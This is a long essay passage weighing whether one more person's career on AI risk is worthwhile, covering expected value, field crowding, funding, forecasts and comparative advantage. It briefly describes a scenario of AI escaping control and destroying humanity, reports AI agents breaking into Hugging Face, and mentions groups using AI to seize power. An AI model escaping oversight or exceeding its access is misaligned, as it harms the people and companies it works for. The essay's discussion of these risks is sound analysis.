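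Baez also defended caution on different grounds, in a passage quoted in the same post. He wrote that averages are a good guide for small, repeated bets, but not necessarily when the stakes are high and "you only live once". However, he wasn't the only person betting, and a group can rely on the average even if each member probably saves nobody. If 1,000 people each take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 23,000.

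This answer works better for medical research than for AI risk. Medical projects can fail independently of one another, but people working on AI risk are all trying to affect the same event, and if they share a mistaken theory they will fail together. Partial success is also easier to achieve in Baez's cause. He told Yudkowsky that disasters vary in size and that a small action now might help one more species survive.

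But long odds alone can't have put him off AI. In 2010 he had said he would rather go down fighting for the planet than give up, even if the chance of success was small.

### How much does anyone owe?

The person who posted extracts from *What To Do* on LessWrong suspected Baez of rationalising. They also admitted that they found the conclusion unbearable, because accepting it seemed to mean giving up everything that didn't contribute to Friendly AI or earn money for it.

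Another commenter pointed out that this problem has little to do with AI. Donations to public health in poor countries can save thousands of lives, and anyone who takes them seriously faces the same demand. Yet most members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to effective charities, have families, read books and pursue other interests.

This is right, and it separates two questions that the word "must" combines: where an hour of altruistic effort does the most good, and how many such hours a person is obliged to give. Yudkowsky's argument is only about the first. Baez could have accepted every premise and still spent his evenings on n-categories, and someone who thinks morality demands every waking hour could still reject premise 3.

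### Other problems affect the same risk

Yudkowsky compared saving species with saving intelligent life as if work on one had no effect on the other. The post that opened the discussion of his interview objected that ordinary events affect existential risk. American involvement in Libya, then in the news, must have had some small influence on that risk, and so must global warming. A hotter world with more wars over food and water may be worse at handling any dangerous technology.

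Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection. Even if a short-term problem does affect existential risk, he said, the leverage won't be perfect, so one has to apply a discount, "probably a large one". He also suspected that people who argue this way chose their cause for other reasons.

Both points are sound, but even a heavily discounted effect greatly changes the comparison. Suppose preventing extinction by AI is worth 1,000,000 units and the direct benefits of solving climate change are worth 1. If solving climate change would also reduce existential risk by one thousandth as much as solving AI safety would, it is worth another 1,000 units, or 1,001 in all. The ratio between the two problems falls from a million to about a thousand. As long as the effect on existential risk is one thousandth as large, the ratio stays below a thousand however large the future is, because a larger future raises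 the value of both risk reductions in proportion.

A thousand to one is still a large ratio, and in 2011 crowding would have made it larger. So on the figures of the time, the objection doesn't show that environmentalism should come first. But it does mean that nobody can win the argument just by adding more galaxies to the estimate. They have to estimate the leverage, which is very hard because it isn't even clear which effects are good. The person who raised Libya had no opinion on whether the intervention made extinction more or less likely. The same uncertainty affects early work on AI safety, which might have helped, done nothing, or drawn talented people into building dangerous systems.

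### A tiny chance of an enormous good

Yudkowsky told Baez that even a large probability of saving many more species could hardly outweigh a tiny probability of saving intelligent life. This is a claim about expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. B will probably save nobody, but its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so somebody who maximises expected value gives to B, and many people would agree. Suppose a Charity C has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ future people. Its expected value is 1,000 lives, a hundred times that of B, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If C's director then announces that the future could hold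 a thousand times as many people, its expected value rises a thousandfold without any new evidence that its programme works.

People on LessWrong knew this problem as Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and claims to be able to affect a vast number of lives. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the number is big enough, paying still has the higher expected value.

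The simplest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, because people who maximise expected utility can otherwise end up, with high probability, needlessly "poor and on death's door". The rule justifies refusing the mugger, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a serious difficulty with any such remedy.

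Imagine that you are certain to save one life, and somebody offers you a ticket that would save ten times as many people with a slightly smaller probability. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that each new ticket makes the expected number of lives saved almost ten times greater, so taking another seems clearly better, no matter how many you have already taken. But if each ticket multiplies the probability by 0.999, the chance of saving anybody after 10,000 tickets is only about 1 in 22,000, even though every step looked like an improvement.

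Stopping is hard to justify too. If Monton's threshold were one in a million, you would accept the 13,808th ticket and treat the 13,809th as worthless, though the two offer almost the same chance and the later one would save ten times as many people. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it implies that you should refuse such tickets, and they find timidity especially hard to accept when other people's lives are at stake. But a theory that implies you should never refuse one is reckless. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, which is hardly more attractive.

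Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, chooses recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. A fanatical person prefers a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large good to a guarantee of a modest one. Wilkinson argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse. Some ways make a person's choices depend on remote events they cannot affect. For example, if extra good lives count for less the more good lives there have already been, then whether a mathematician should choose a career that gambles on future lives could depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt.

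Wilkinson's paper and the one presenting the ticket paradox give similar accounts of the costs of timidity, and differ mainly over whether those costs make recklessness acceptable. Wilkinson's case is strong in theory but much weaker as career advice, because it assumes that the probabilities are known. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can reason passably about chances of 1 in 100, and with practice about 1 in 10,000, but at around one in a billion they confuse themselves more than they learn. If an estimate of one in a trillion could be wrong by a factor of a million, the expected value could be wrong by the same factor. The expected value could also be negative, if the work is about as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it.

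### How long is the future?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who believe existential risk is high should often think reducing it now is worth less, because a civilisation that survives this century would still have to survive later ones.

Suppose that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction and that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount. The expected number of centuries to come is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the expected number to 0.81 × (1 + 4) = 4.05, a gain of a twentieth of a century, or five years. If the risk is only 2% a century, the same one-point cut raises the expected number from 49 to 49.5, a gain of 50 years. So the more dangerous the future is, the less a one-point cut achieves. Even removing this century's risk completely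 gains only one century in either case.

Five years of everything the world has to offer is still an enormous benefit. But Bostrom assumed a billion-year future, which made the same one-percentage-point cut in risk worth 10 million years. Anyone who used that larger figure to dismiss climate change would have to redo the comparison with the smaller one.

The estimate is large again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. Humanity can then expect about 8,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. But Yudkowsky's theory included the drop, because a friendly superintelligence could protect humanity from later dangers. Premise 2 therefore depends on AI being a problem that people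 solve once. If each new generation of AI systems brings its own risk of extinction, solving the problem for this generation adds far less to humanity's expected future.

### The Singularity Institute in 2012

Donors had to decide whether any of this justified funding an organisation. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was the main one trying to develop a theory of Friendly AI. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend it. Supporters had told him that the institute's goal was so important that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's Mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent members, including Yudkowsky, didn't accept it either.

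His other objections were more specific. He thought that if the institute ever launched an AI it believed to be friendly, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, because a complicated plan that nobody can test usually fails. He also put the chance above 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. And he complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

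None of these figures makes the chance of success astronomically small. Two probabilities of up to 10% might still leave a chance of about 1%, which would be more than enough to matter with the whole future at stake. Karnofsky's case depended more on his expectation that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build AI agents that act on their own, whereas ordinary software works as a tool that gives people information and lets them decide.

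He also denied that an organisation deserves support because it is the only one working on an important cause, which bears on Yudkowsky's third premise. A neglected cause has room for good work, but the first project to take it up may be a bad one. Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk set money aside until something better came along. Somebody choosing a career could similarly build skills first.

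Some of his objections have held up better than others. He thought AI that worked as a tool should be the default expectation, but companies have since put much effort into building agents. He had never dismissed the cause, and in the same post he called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy. By 2016 he had seen better evidence and better things to do, and had come to think AI was more urgent. He made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell's research, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic. His career is some evidence that the case for working on AI grew stronger after 2012, but not for the argument from tiny probabilities, which he had rejected.

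### If the risk isn't tiny

Yudkowsky's remark to Baez about tiny probabilities fits badly with what he said elsewhere. In the argument that followed *What To Do*, he put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. He also told the institute's supporters never to answer "AI risks are small" by saying that a small probability is still worth addressing, because that reply sounds like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability.

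One commenter asked for calculations to support even a 1% risk. Another broke the scenario into steps: people write a program as intelligent as a human, it improves itself beyond prediction, it escapes control, and it is able to destroy humanity. Multiplying rough guesses for these steps gave at least 12%, provided that civilisation lasted long enough. That estimate is only as reliable as the guesses, but it addresses how likely the risk is, instead of using the size of the future to avoid the question.

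A risk of this size is too large for Pascal's Mugging to be a worry. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that most people who work on AI safety don't think the danger is remote, and that the paradoxes are unlikely to apply to a baseline risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent investigation and precautions are justified if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. This doesn't settle what form the investigation and precautions should take or who should work on them.

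At these probabilities, the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. *AI might kill everyone* estimates the risk at 1 or 2%, which the writer's friends in effective altruism consider optimistic, and concludes that a person is a lot more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. The writer's own figures don't support that, because roads kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 2% of all deaths, which makes the two risks about the same size. But most countries spend heavily on road safety, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on people in the distant future.

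Counting only the living also makes Thorstad's argument irrelevant, because that argument concerns later centuries. But each person's chance of making the difference is still small. Suppose there is a 2% risk that AI kills all eight billion people, and that 10,000 people reduce it to 1.8% by spending their careers on the problem. On average, each reduces the risk by 0.002/10,000, or one in five million. If each ignored any probability below one in a million, as Monton's rule might allow, none of them would work on the problem, and humanity would lose a one-in-500 chance of being saved. For work that people do together, it makes more sense to judge the probability for the whole group and then ask what one more member adds.

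In expectation, the 10,000 people in this example save 16 million lives, or 1,600 each. If a typical newcomer matches that average, and our mathematician could save 100 people by working on something else, she should work on AI risk if she would be at least a sixteenth as productive there as the typical newcomer. If the same 10,000 people cut the risk by only a hundredth of its size instead of a tenth, each would save 160 lives, and she would need to be at least five-eighths as productive.

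## What is one more person's work on superintelligence worth today?

When Yudkowsky argued with Baez in 2011, he could say that almost nobody worked on making superintelligence safe. Stephen McAleese (2025) estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people did by September 2025, up from his estimate of 400 for 2022. This growth weakens the argument from neglectedness but does not reverse it. Many forecasters expect powerful AI soon enough that a newcomer also has to ask whether she can finish her work in time.

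### Counting people and money

McAleese's figure is in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. He used an AI search tool to help find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. His totals were 620 people in 68 active organisations doing technical research, and 489 in 45 organisations working on policy, governance or advocacy. The number outside technical research had risen fivefold since 2022, but some of the rise may come from a wider search.

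Some entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Another reader objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who do the same work under another name. The reader expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

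He may also have missed people inside AI companies, since his lists include only 105 people across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean about 200 to 400 people. Allowing for omissions and another year of growth, the total could plausibly be 2,000 in late 2026.

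The companies' own figures are more reliable, but they include salespeople and lawyers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took Anthropic's headcount from its stock market registration filing, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* took its 2025 spending from an earlier draft. For OpenAI, The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* summarises a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources.

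Climate change and malaria make useful comparisons. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates "green jobs" by adding up employment in industries that protect the environment, including some that have little to do with the climate. The Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* adds up public and private investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2024* estimates what governments and donors spend on malaria. A headcount for malaria would mean little, because much of the work falls to nurses and village health workers who also treat other diseases.

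| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | about 1,100 in 2025 (McAleese) | perhaps $0.2 to $1.3 billion a year (estimate explained below) |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 in September 2026 (EconoTimes) | $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025 (Business Standard) |
| OpenAI | 4,500 in March 2026, with 8,000 planned by the end of the year (The Decoder) | |
| Climate change | 690,900 in the UK alone in 2023 | $1.9 trillion worldwide in 2023 |
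| Malaria | | $4 billion worldwide in 2023 |

The spending estimate for AI safety is only McAleese's headcount of 1,100 people multiplied by a guess at what each person costs. At $200,000 a year each, they cost $220 million. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or roughly $1.2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees. At that rate, the AI safety headcount would cost $1.3 billion. Even this higher figure is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent in 2025 and a third of what the world spends on malaria.

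It leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use, which is hard to estimate from outside. Anthropic's filing gives no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did disclose that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for research that AI was driving. One week that the company chose is limited evidence. Taking 6% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*) wouldn't give its spending on safety computing either, since much of that computing serves customers.

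### What crowding does to a newcomer's contribution

The logarithmic model assumes that every doubling of a field does the same amount of good. One more person then adds about k/N, where N is the number of people already in the field and k stands for everything else that matters about the problem. A newcomer to a field of 1,100 adds about one eleventh as much as a newcomer to a field of 100.

If k is the same for AI safety and for the environment, a newcomer to AI safety, a field of 1,100 people, still adds about 628 times as much as a newcomer to Britain's 690,900 green jobs. But many people in green jobs run recycling plants or insulate houses, so our mathematician would need to count only the far fewer who do mathematics for climate science.

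The factor of eleven assumes that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its size. If it grows with the square root instead, a newcomer to a field of 1,100 people adds about 30% of what they would add to a field of 100, rather than 9%. There is little evidence for choosing between these curves, and the right one may differ between kinds of work, such as interpreting neural networks and drafting laws.

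It also matters whether k has changed since 2011. Someone who in 2011 saw a 5% chance that powerful AI would arrive during their career, and now sees a 50% chance, should multiply k by about ten, assuming the work matters only if AI arrives in that time. This would almost offset the effect of crowding, so the field's growth alone doesn't show that joining has become less worthwhile.

If the AI safety field was still too small in 2011 for people to specialise, check one another's work or train anyone, someone who joined in 2011 added less than logarithmic returns would imply.

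When mentors are scarce, the value of one more person depends on their experience. Suppose 200 experienced researchers can each supervise four beginners, and 800 beginners already have places. One more beginner adds very little, however important the problem is, but one more experienced researcher adds their own work and makes room for four more beginners. The average newcomer's contribution, k/N, is therefore a poor estimate for either of them.

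Money and people also affect each other's value. Much of the field's money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Forbes India's *Change agents* puts their giving at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and more than $4 billion in all, the largest share of which has gone to global health. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. In September, Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies going public.

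Anthropic has since gone public. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 28 times what Tuna and Moskovitz had given to all causes. Much of it may go to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

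If a tenth of the founders' pledge reached AI safety over ten years, the field would gain about $1.1 billion a year. Its budget starts at $220 million, so if returns to money are logarithmic, a dollar donated after the increase would do about a sixth as much good as one donated before it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, made the general point in December 2025 that donors' dollars are worth more now if large sums are about to reach the charities they care about. Earning for a decade and then donating to AI safety therefore looks like a weak plan for our mathematician.

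Extra funding may instead make a person's work more valuable. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." People have to turn that money into useful research or institutions, so someone who can start a project or judge which projects deserve a grant may add more when the field is well funded.

### Will the work be finished in time?

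Some projects take ten years to pay off. If superintelligence arrives in year six, it may redo the project in an afternoon, or change the world so much that nobody needs the result. Let V be what the project would be worth if nothing interrupted it, p the probability that superintelligence arrives before it pays off, and s the share of its value that would survive the arrival. The project's expected value is then

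V × [1 − p(1 − s)].

One forecast that puts AGI early comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters there gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems.

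The late forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). Its experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050. These experts and the Metaculus forecasters were partly forecasting different things. Metaculus requires a system that can handle a robot, while the institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, such as law, accounting and programming.

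The systems in both forecasts might be able to redo an intellectual project, though neither forecast is exactly about superintelligence. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, and a tenth of the project's value would survive arrival. If the median is six years away, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/6), or about 69%. If it is 24 years away, the chance is 25%, or 20% after allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century.

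| | Metaculus, 2032 | Expert panel, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives before a two-year project pays off | 21% | 4% |
| Share of the project's value left | 81% | 96% |
| Chance that AI arrives before a ten-year project pays off | 69% | 20% |
| Share of the project's value left | 38% | 82% |

Under the early forecast, a ten-year project has to be more than twice as valuable as a two-year project to be the better choice. Under the late forecast, it has to be only about 17% more valuable. Someone who finds the two forecasts equally plausible can average the shares, which gives 60% for the long project and 89% for the short one, so the long project would have to be about one and a half times as valuable. Averaging is better than planning everything around one date.

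The value of s can matter more than the forecast. If 80% of the value would survive, the ten-year project keeps 86% of its value even under the early forecast. A law governing how companies deploy superintelligence might have an s that high, because its main effect comes after the arrival. A mathematical proof that any sufficiently capable AI could find for itself would keep almost none of its value.

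AI systems can already redo some safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on an open-ended AI safety problem, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, but the computing cost about $18,000. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and AI is better suited to research with a measurable target than to deciding what to measure. Still, a newcomer who plans to spend three years learning to run such experiments should expect s to be small.

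The formula still overstates the value of slow projects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a discovery is worth only what people gain by having it earlier than they otherwise would. If our mathematician proves a theorem in year ten that an AI would prove in year twelve, she contributes two years' use of the theorem, however long people go on using it. Bostrom suggests that mathematicians and philosophers could leave some of their questions to more capable successors and work on making sure those successors exist and are safe.

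That is a harsh judgment of her present job, though it leaves out the pleasure of doing mathematics and what her students learn. The same reasoning applies to parts of AI safety. If a method of control would have appeared six months later anyway, finding it now is worth very little if AI is still twenty years away, but it could be worth more than any previous head start in research if AI arrives during those six months.

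### When to do which kind of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether such work is more useful early or late. His main reason for doing it later is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see a distant danger clearly and may prepare for the wrong one, but they know much more about it shortly before it arrives. Researchers who can experiment on today's AI systems have an advantage that nobody had in 2011.

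But Ord argues that several kinds of work are better done early. Setting a field's course is easier while the field is small and hasn't committed to an approach. Improving one's own skills early benefits all the years of work that follow. Recruiting other people multiplies the labour available later. On his account, people should therefore do these things while the danger is distant and move towards direct work on it as it approaches.

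The value of recruiting others depends heavily on how soon AI arrives. If the mathematician spends a year persuading two people to join the field and AI arrives six years after she starts, they will have ten years to work on the problem between them. If AI arrives after two years, they will have two years between them, most of which they will spend learning the basics. If it arrives after eighteen months, she would have done better to work on the problem herself, assuming she already knew how.

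We can combine Ord's argument with the crowding model by counting all the work people will do before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the field starts with 1,100 people and grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical staff. It would complete about 11,000 person-years of work by 2032 and about 500,000 by 2050. If returns to total work are logarithmic, one more person-year would do about 45 times as much good if superintelligence arrives in 2032 than if it arrives in 2050.

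This is a serious argument for planning as if AI will arrive early, even for somebody who thinks it probably won't. If the early date has only a 10% chance, work aimed at it would still do more good in expectation than equally useful work aimed at 2050. But work aimed at the early date may be less useful, because six years may be too few to solve the problem at all, and rushed work may be useless if AI arrives late. The figure of 45 also assumes that growth of 21% continues for 24 years, which would leave the field with more than 100,000 people.

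### 80,000 Hours makes its choice

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that influences many people's careers, decided to put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to advise on many others. In its original announcement, it argued that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that people had so far done fairly little to reduce the risks.

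The organisation planned to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its old articles online but might promote them less, and it would set a higher standard for listing jobs in other fields on its job board. It accepted that other causes would become more neglected as a result and invited people to start new projects to serve them. It also wrote that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI, which some people overlooked in the debate that followed.

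Rocky, a commenter on the announcement, was convinced by the new direction but sad to lose the old organisation, because 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and an audience as an adviser on many causes, and smaller groups couldn't replace that quickly. Rocky wanted the AI work to have its own name. Rocky added that if AGI really was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

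80,000 Hours replied that a separate website was still possible, but that it mainly had to decide how to use its existing staff and audience. It thought its site failed to convey how urgent AI was, and it wanted to be honest about its views. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks was important, and said it would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI. That answers part of Rocky's point, since preventing an engineered pandemic can meet that test, but it doesn't help someone who wants advice on factory farming from people still studying it.

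A newcomer who posts as BiologyTranslated objected for a more personal reason in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*. The writer had moved from clinical medicine to preventing pandemics after finding the site's long list of problems, partly thanks to its coaching. Someone arriving after the change, the writer worried, might feel pushed into AI before being ready to question it, or give up. The writer also complained that the change came without warning and that sending large numbers of people into one field brings diminishing returns. A commenter partly persuaded the writer by answering that effective altruism had favoured AI for years and that it was better to say so openly.

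An adviser can move enough people to change the size of a field, so diminishing returns could matter to its decision. Suppose 80,000 Hours brings 1,000 people into a field of 1,100. Under the logarithmic model, each adds on average about 71% of what the first of them adds. That loss is modest, so the decision depends much more on whether the extra people find useful work and on what they would otherwise have done.

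Others worried about credibility. If AI stalls at an impressive but manageable level, an adviser that concentrated on it could look foolish for years. Staff accepted this. One said that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and that they would still feel good about having expressed their uncertain views. Another participant asked why people focused on the damage from being wrong rather than the credit for being right. The credit may be less useful than the damage is harmful. If AGI arrives in 2030 and 80,000 Hours predicted it, there may be little time left to use the extra trust, but if AGI doesn't arrive, a damaged reputation could hamper its advice for decades.

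Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and a note on the page explains that the organisation considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. 80,000 Hours hasn't reversed its decision, but the later forecast makes slower projects more attractive. A student who dropped a four-year degree because of the earlier date would have reason to reconsider.

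### More than alignment

80,000 Hours was already asking how to make AGI "go well", which covers more than making AI do what people intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and 80,000 Hours co-founder William MacAskill, describes what else it covers. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans, so even if AI started with a modest share of the world's research, it would soon be doing most of it.

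Institutions wouldn't speed up to match. If a hundred years of events happened in ten, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, and officials would still need to sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list many "grand challenges" besides AI escaping human control. New weapons could become easy to make. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space and what rights, if any, digital minds should have.

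MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should work on alignment and leave some of these problems, because aligned superintelligence could solve them for us. But some choices will come before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities will close early. For example, a better AI's advice on preventing coups would come too late if a group had already used AI to take over a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse's test for whether to work on a problem now is close to Bostrom's. They ask whether waiting for better help would be too late.

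The choice of challenge can greatly change what a newcomer adds. McAleese's total of 1,100 people covers the whole field, and some of the challenges on the list may have only ten people working on them. If returns are logarithmic, an eleventh person there would add as much as a newcomer to a field of 1,100, even if the challenge were only one 110th as important. But some challenges may have only ten people because nobody knows what an eleventh could usefully do. For example, it is easier to see how a lawyer could help prevent coups than how anyone could now write rules for distant galaxies.

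### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of all this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people remained in control. They accept that AI methods can improve quickly, but argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products are separate processes, and that the last is slow. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, not just replace the steam engine.

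They also reject the usual picture of superintelligence. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people have always gained power by using tools. A system's intelligence doesn't by itself give it power, and companies and governments can decide how much power to give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they think ordinary methods from engineering and security, such as audits and limits on what a system can access, will provide much of that control.

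Anthropic's sales have since grown much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with factories would suggest. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and that customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900. But buying a tool is only the first step in reorganising work around it, and revenue doesn't show how far customers have gone. The break-in at Hugging Face challenges the pair's case more, because the agents were working inside a company that had every reason to control them and didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better engineering would have contained the agents, which may be true and is also a reason to pay more people to do that engineering.

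If they are right, k for work on superintelligence is much smaller than its advocates believe, and the discount for early arrival almost disappears. A ten-year project then keeps nearly all its value, and our mathematician needn't rush to retrain. She would still have plenty to do on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that build resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers never failing.

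MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear concentrated power, so some work makes sense on either view. Suppose an alignment project is worth 100 if an intelligence explosion happens and 5 if it doesn't, while better defences against cyberattacks are worth 40 either way. The alignment project is then the better choice only for someone who thinks the chance of an explosion is above 37%. These values are invented, and someone who thinks the whole future depends on alignment would value the project at far more than 100 if an explosion happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation itself, because they think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. They prefer policies that work tolerably well whichever view is right. That preference would favour the cyber defences even for someone whose guess was somewhat above 37%.

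## What does comparative advantage say, and when does it apply?

Yudkowsky told Baez to consider scope, marginal impact and comparative advantage together. He used "comparative advantage" loosely, to mean how well Baez's talents suited the work. Economists use the term more narrowly. It comes from the theory of foreign trade, where it explains why a country might import something it could make more easily than the country selling it.

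### Cloth and wine

The classic example is in David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo, an English economist, imagined how many men would have to work for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth or wine in each of two countries:

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

In Ricardo's example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make either wine or cloth, so it has an absolute advantage in both. He argued that Portugal would still gain by making wine and buying its cloth from England.

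This is because England gives up less wine than Portugal to make the same cloth. The 100 men who make England's cloth could have made 100/120 = 0.83 of a quantity of wine, while the 90 men who would make it in Portugal could have made 90/80 = 1.125 quantities. Economists call the wine given up the opportunity cost of the cloth. If each country makes one quantity of each good for itself, the work takes 390 men. If England makes both quantities of cloth and Portugal both quantities of wine, it takes 200 + 160 = 360. When they swap one quantity of cloth for one of wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90.

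The rule behind this is general. Suppose that for each extra unit of cloth, Ann gives up *a* units of wine and Ben gives up *b*, where *a* is less than *b*. If Ann makes one more unit of cloth and Ben makes one fewer, the amount of cloth stays the same, but the amount of wine falls by *a* and rises by *b*, so total wine increases. Cloth should therefore come from whoever gives up less wine to make it. This argument holds whether Ann is fast or slow. Ann also can't give up less than Ben for both goods, because each extra unit of wine requires her to give up 1/*a* units of cloth, which is more than Ben's 1/*b*.

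A person can have a comparative advantage without doing anything better than everyone else, though people often think the term means that. England did nothing better than Portugal and still had a comparative advantage. Being the best at something doesn't guarantee a comparative advantage in it either. Suppose our mathematician understands some small class of equations better than anybody alive. She has an absolute advantage in studying them, but to decide whether to continue, she would also need to know what else she could do with the time, and who would do that other work if she didn't.

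Ricardo noticed that his result depends on people and money staying where they are. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's cloth-making capital and labour moved to Portugal, so that wine and cloth were both made there. He thought this didn't happen because people are reluctant to leave home or to trust their wealth to a foreign government. A person's working hours are even less mobile than English capital, since nobody can transfer them to someone more productive, but people can sell their hours and use the money to pay for someone else's.

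### The lawyer at the soup kitchen

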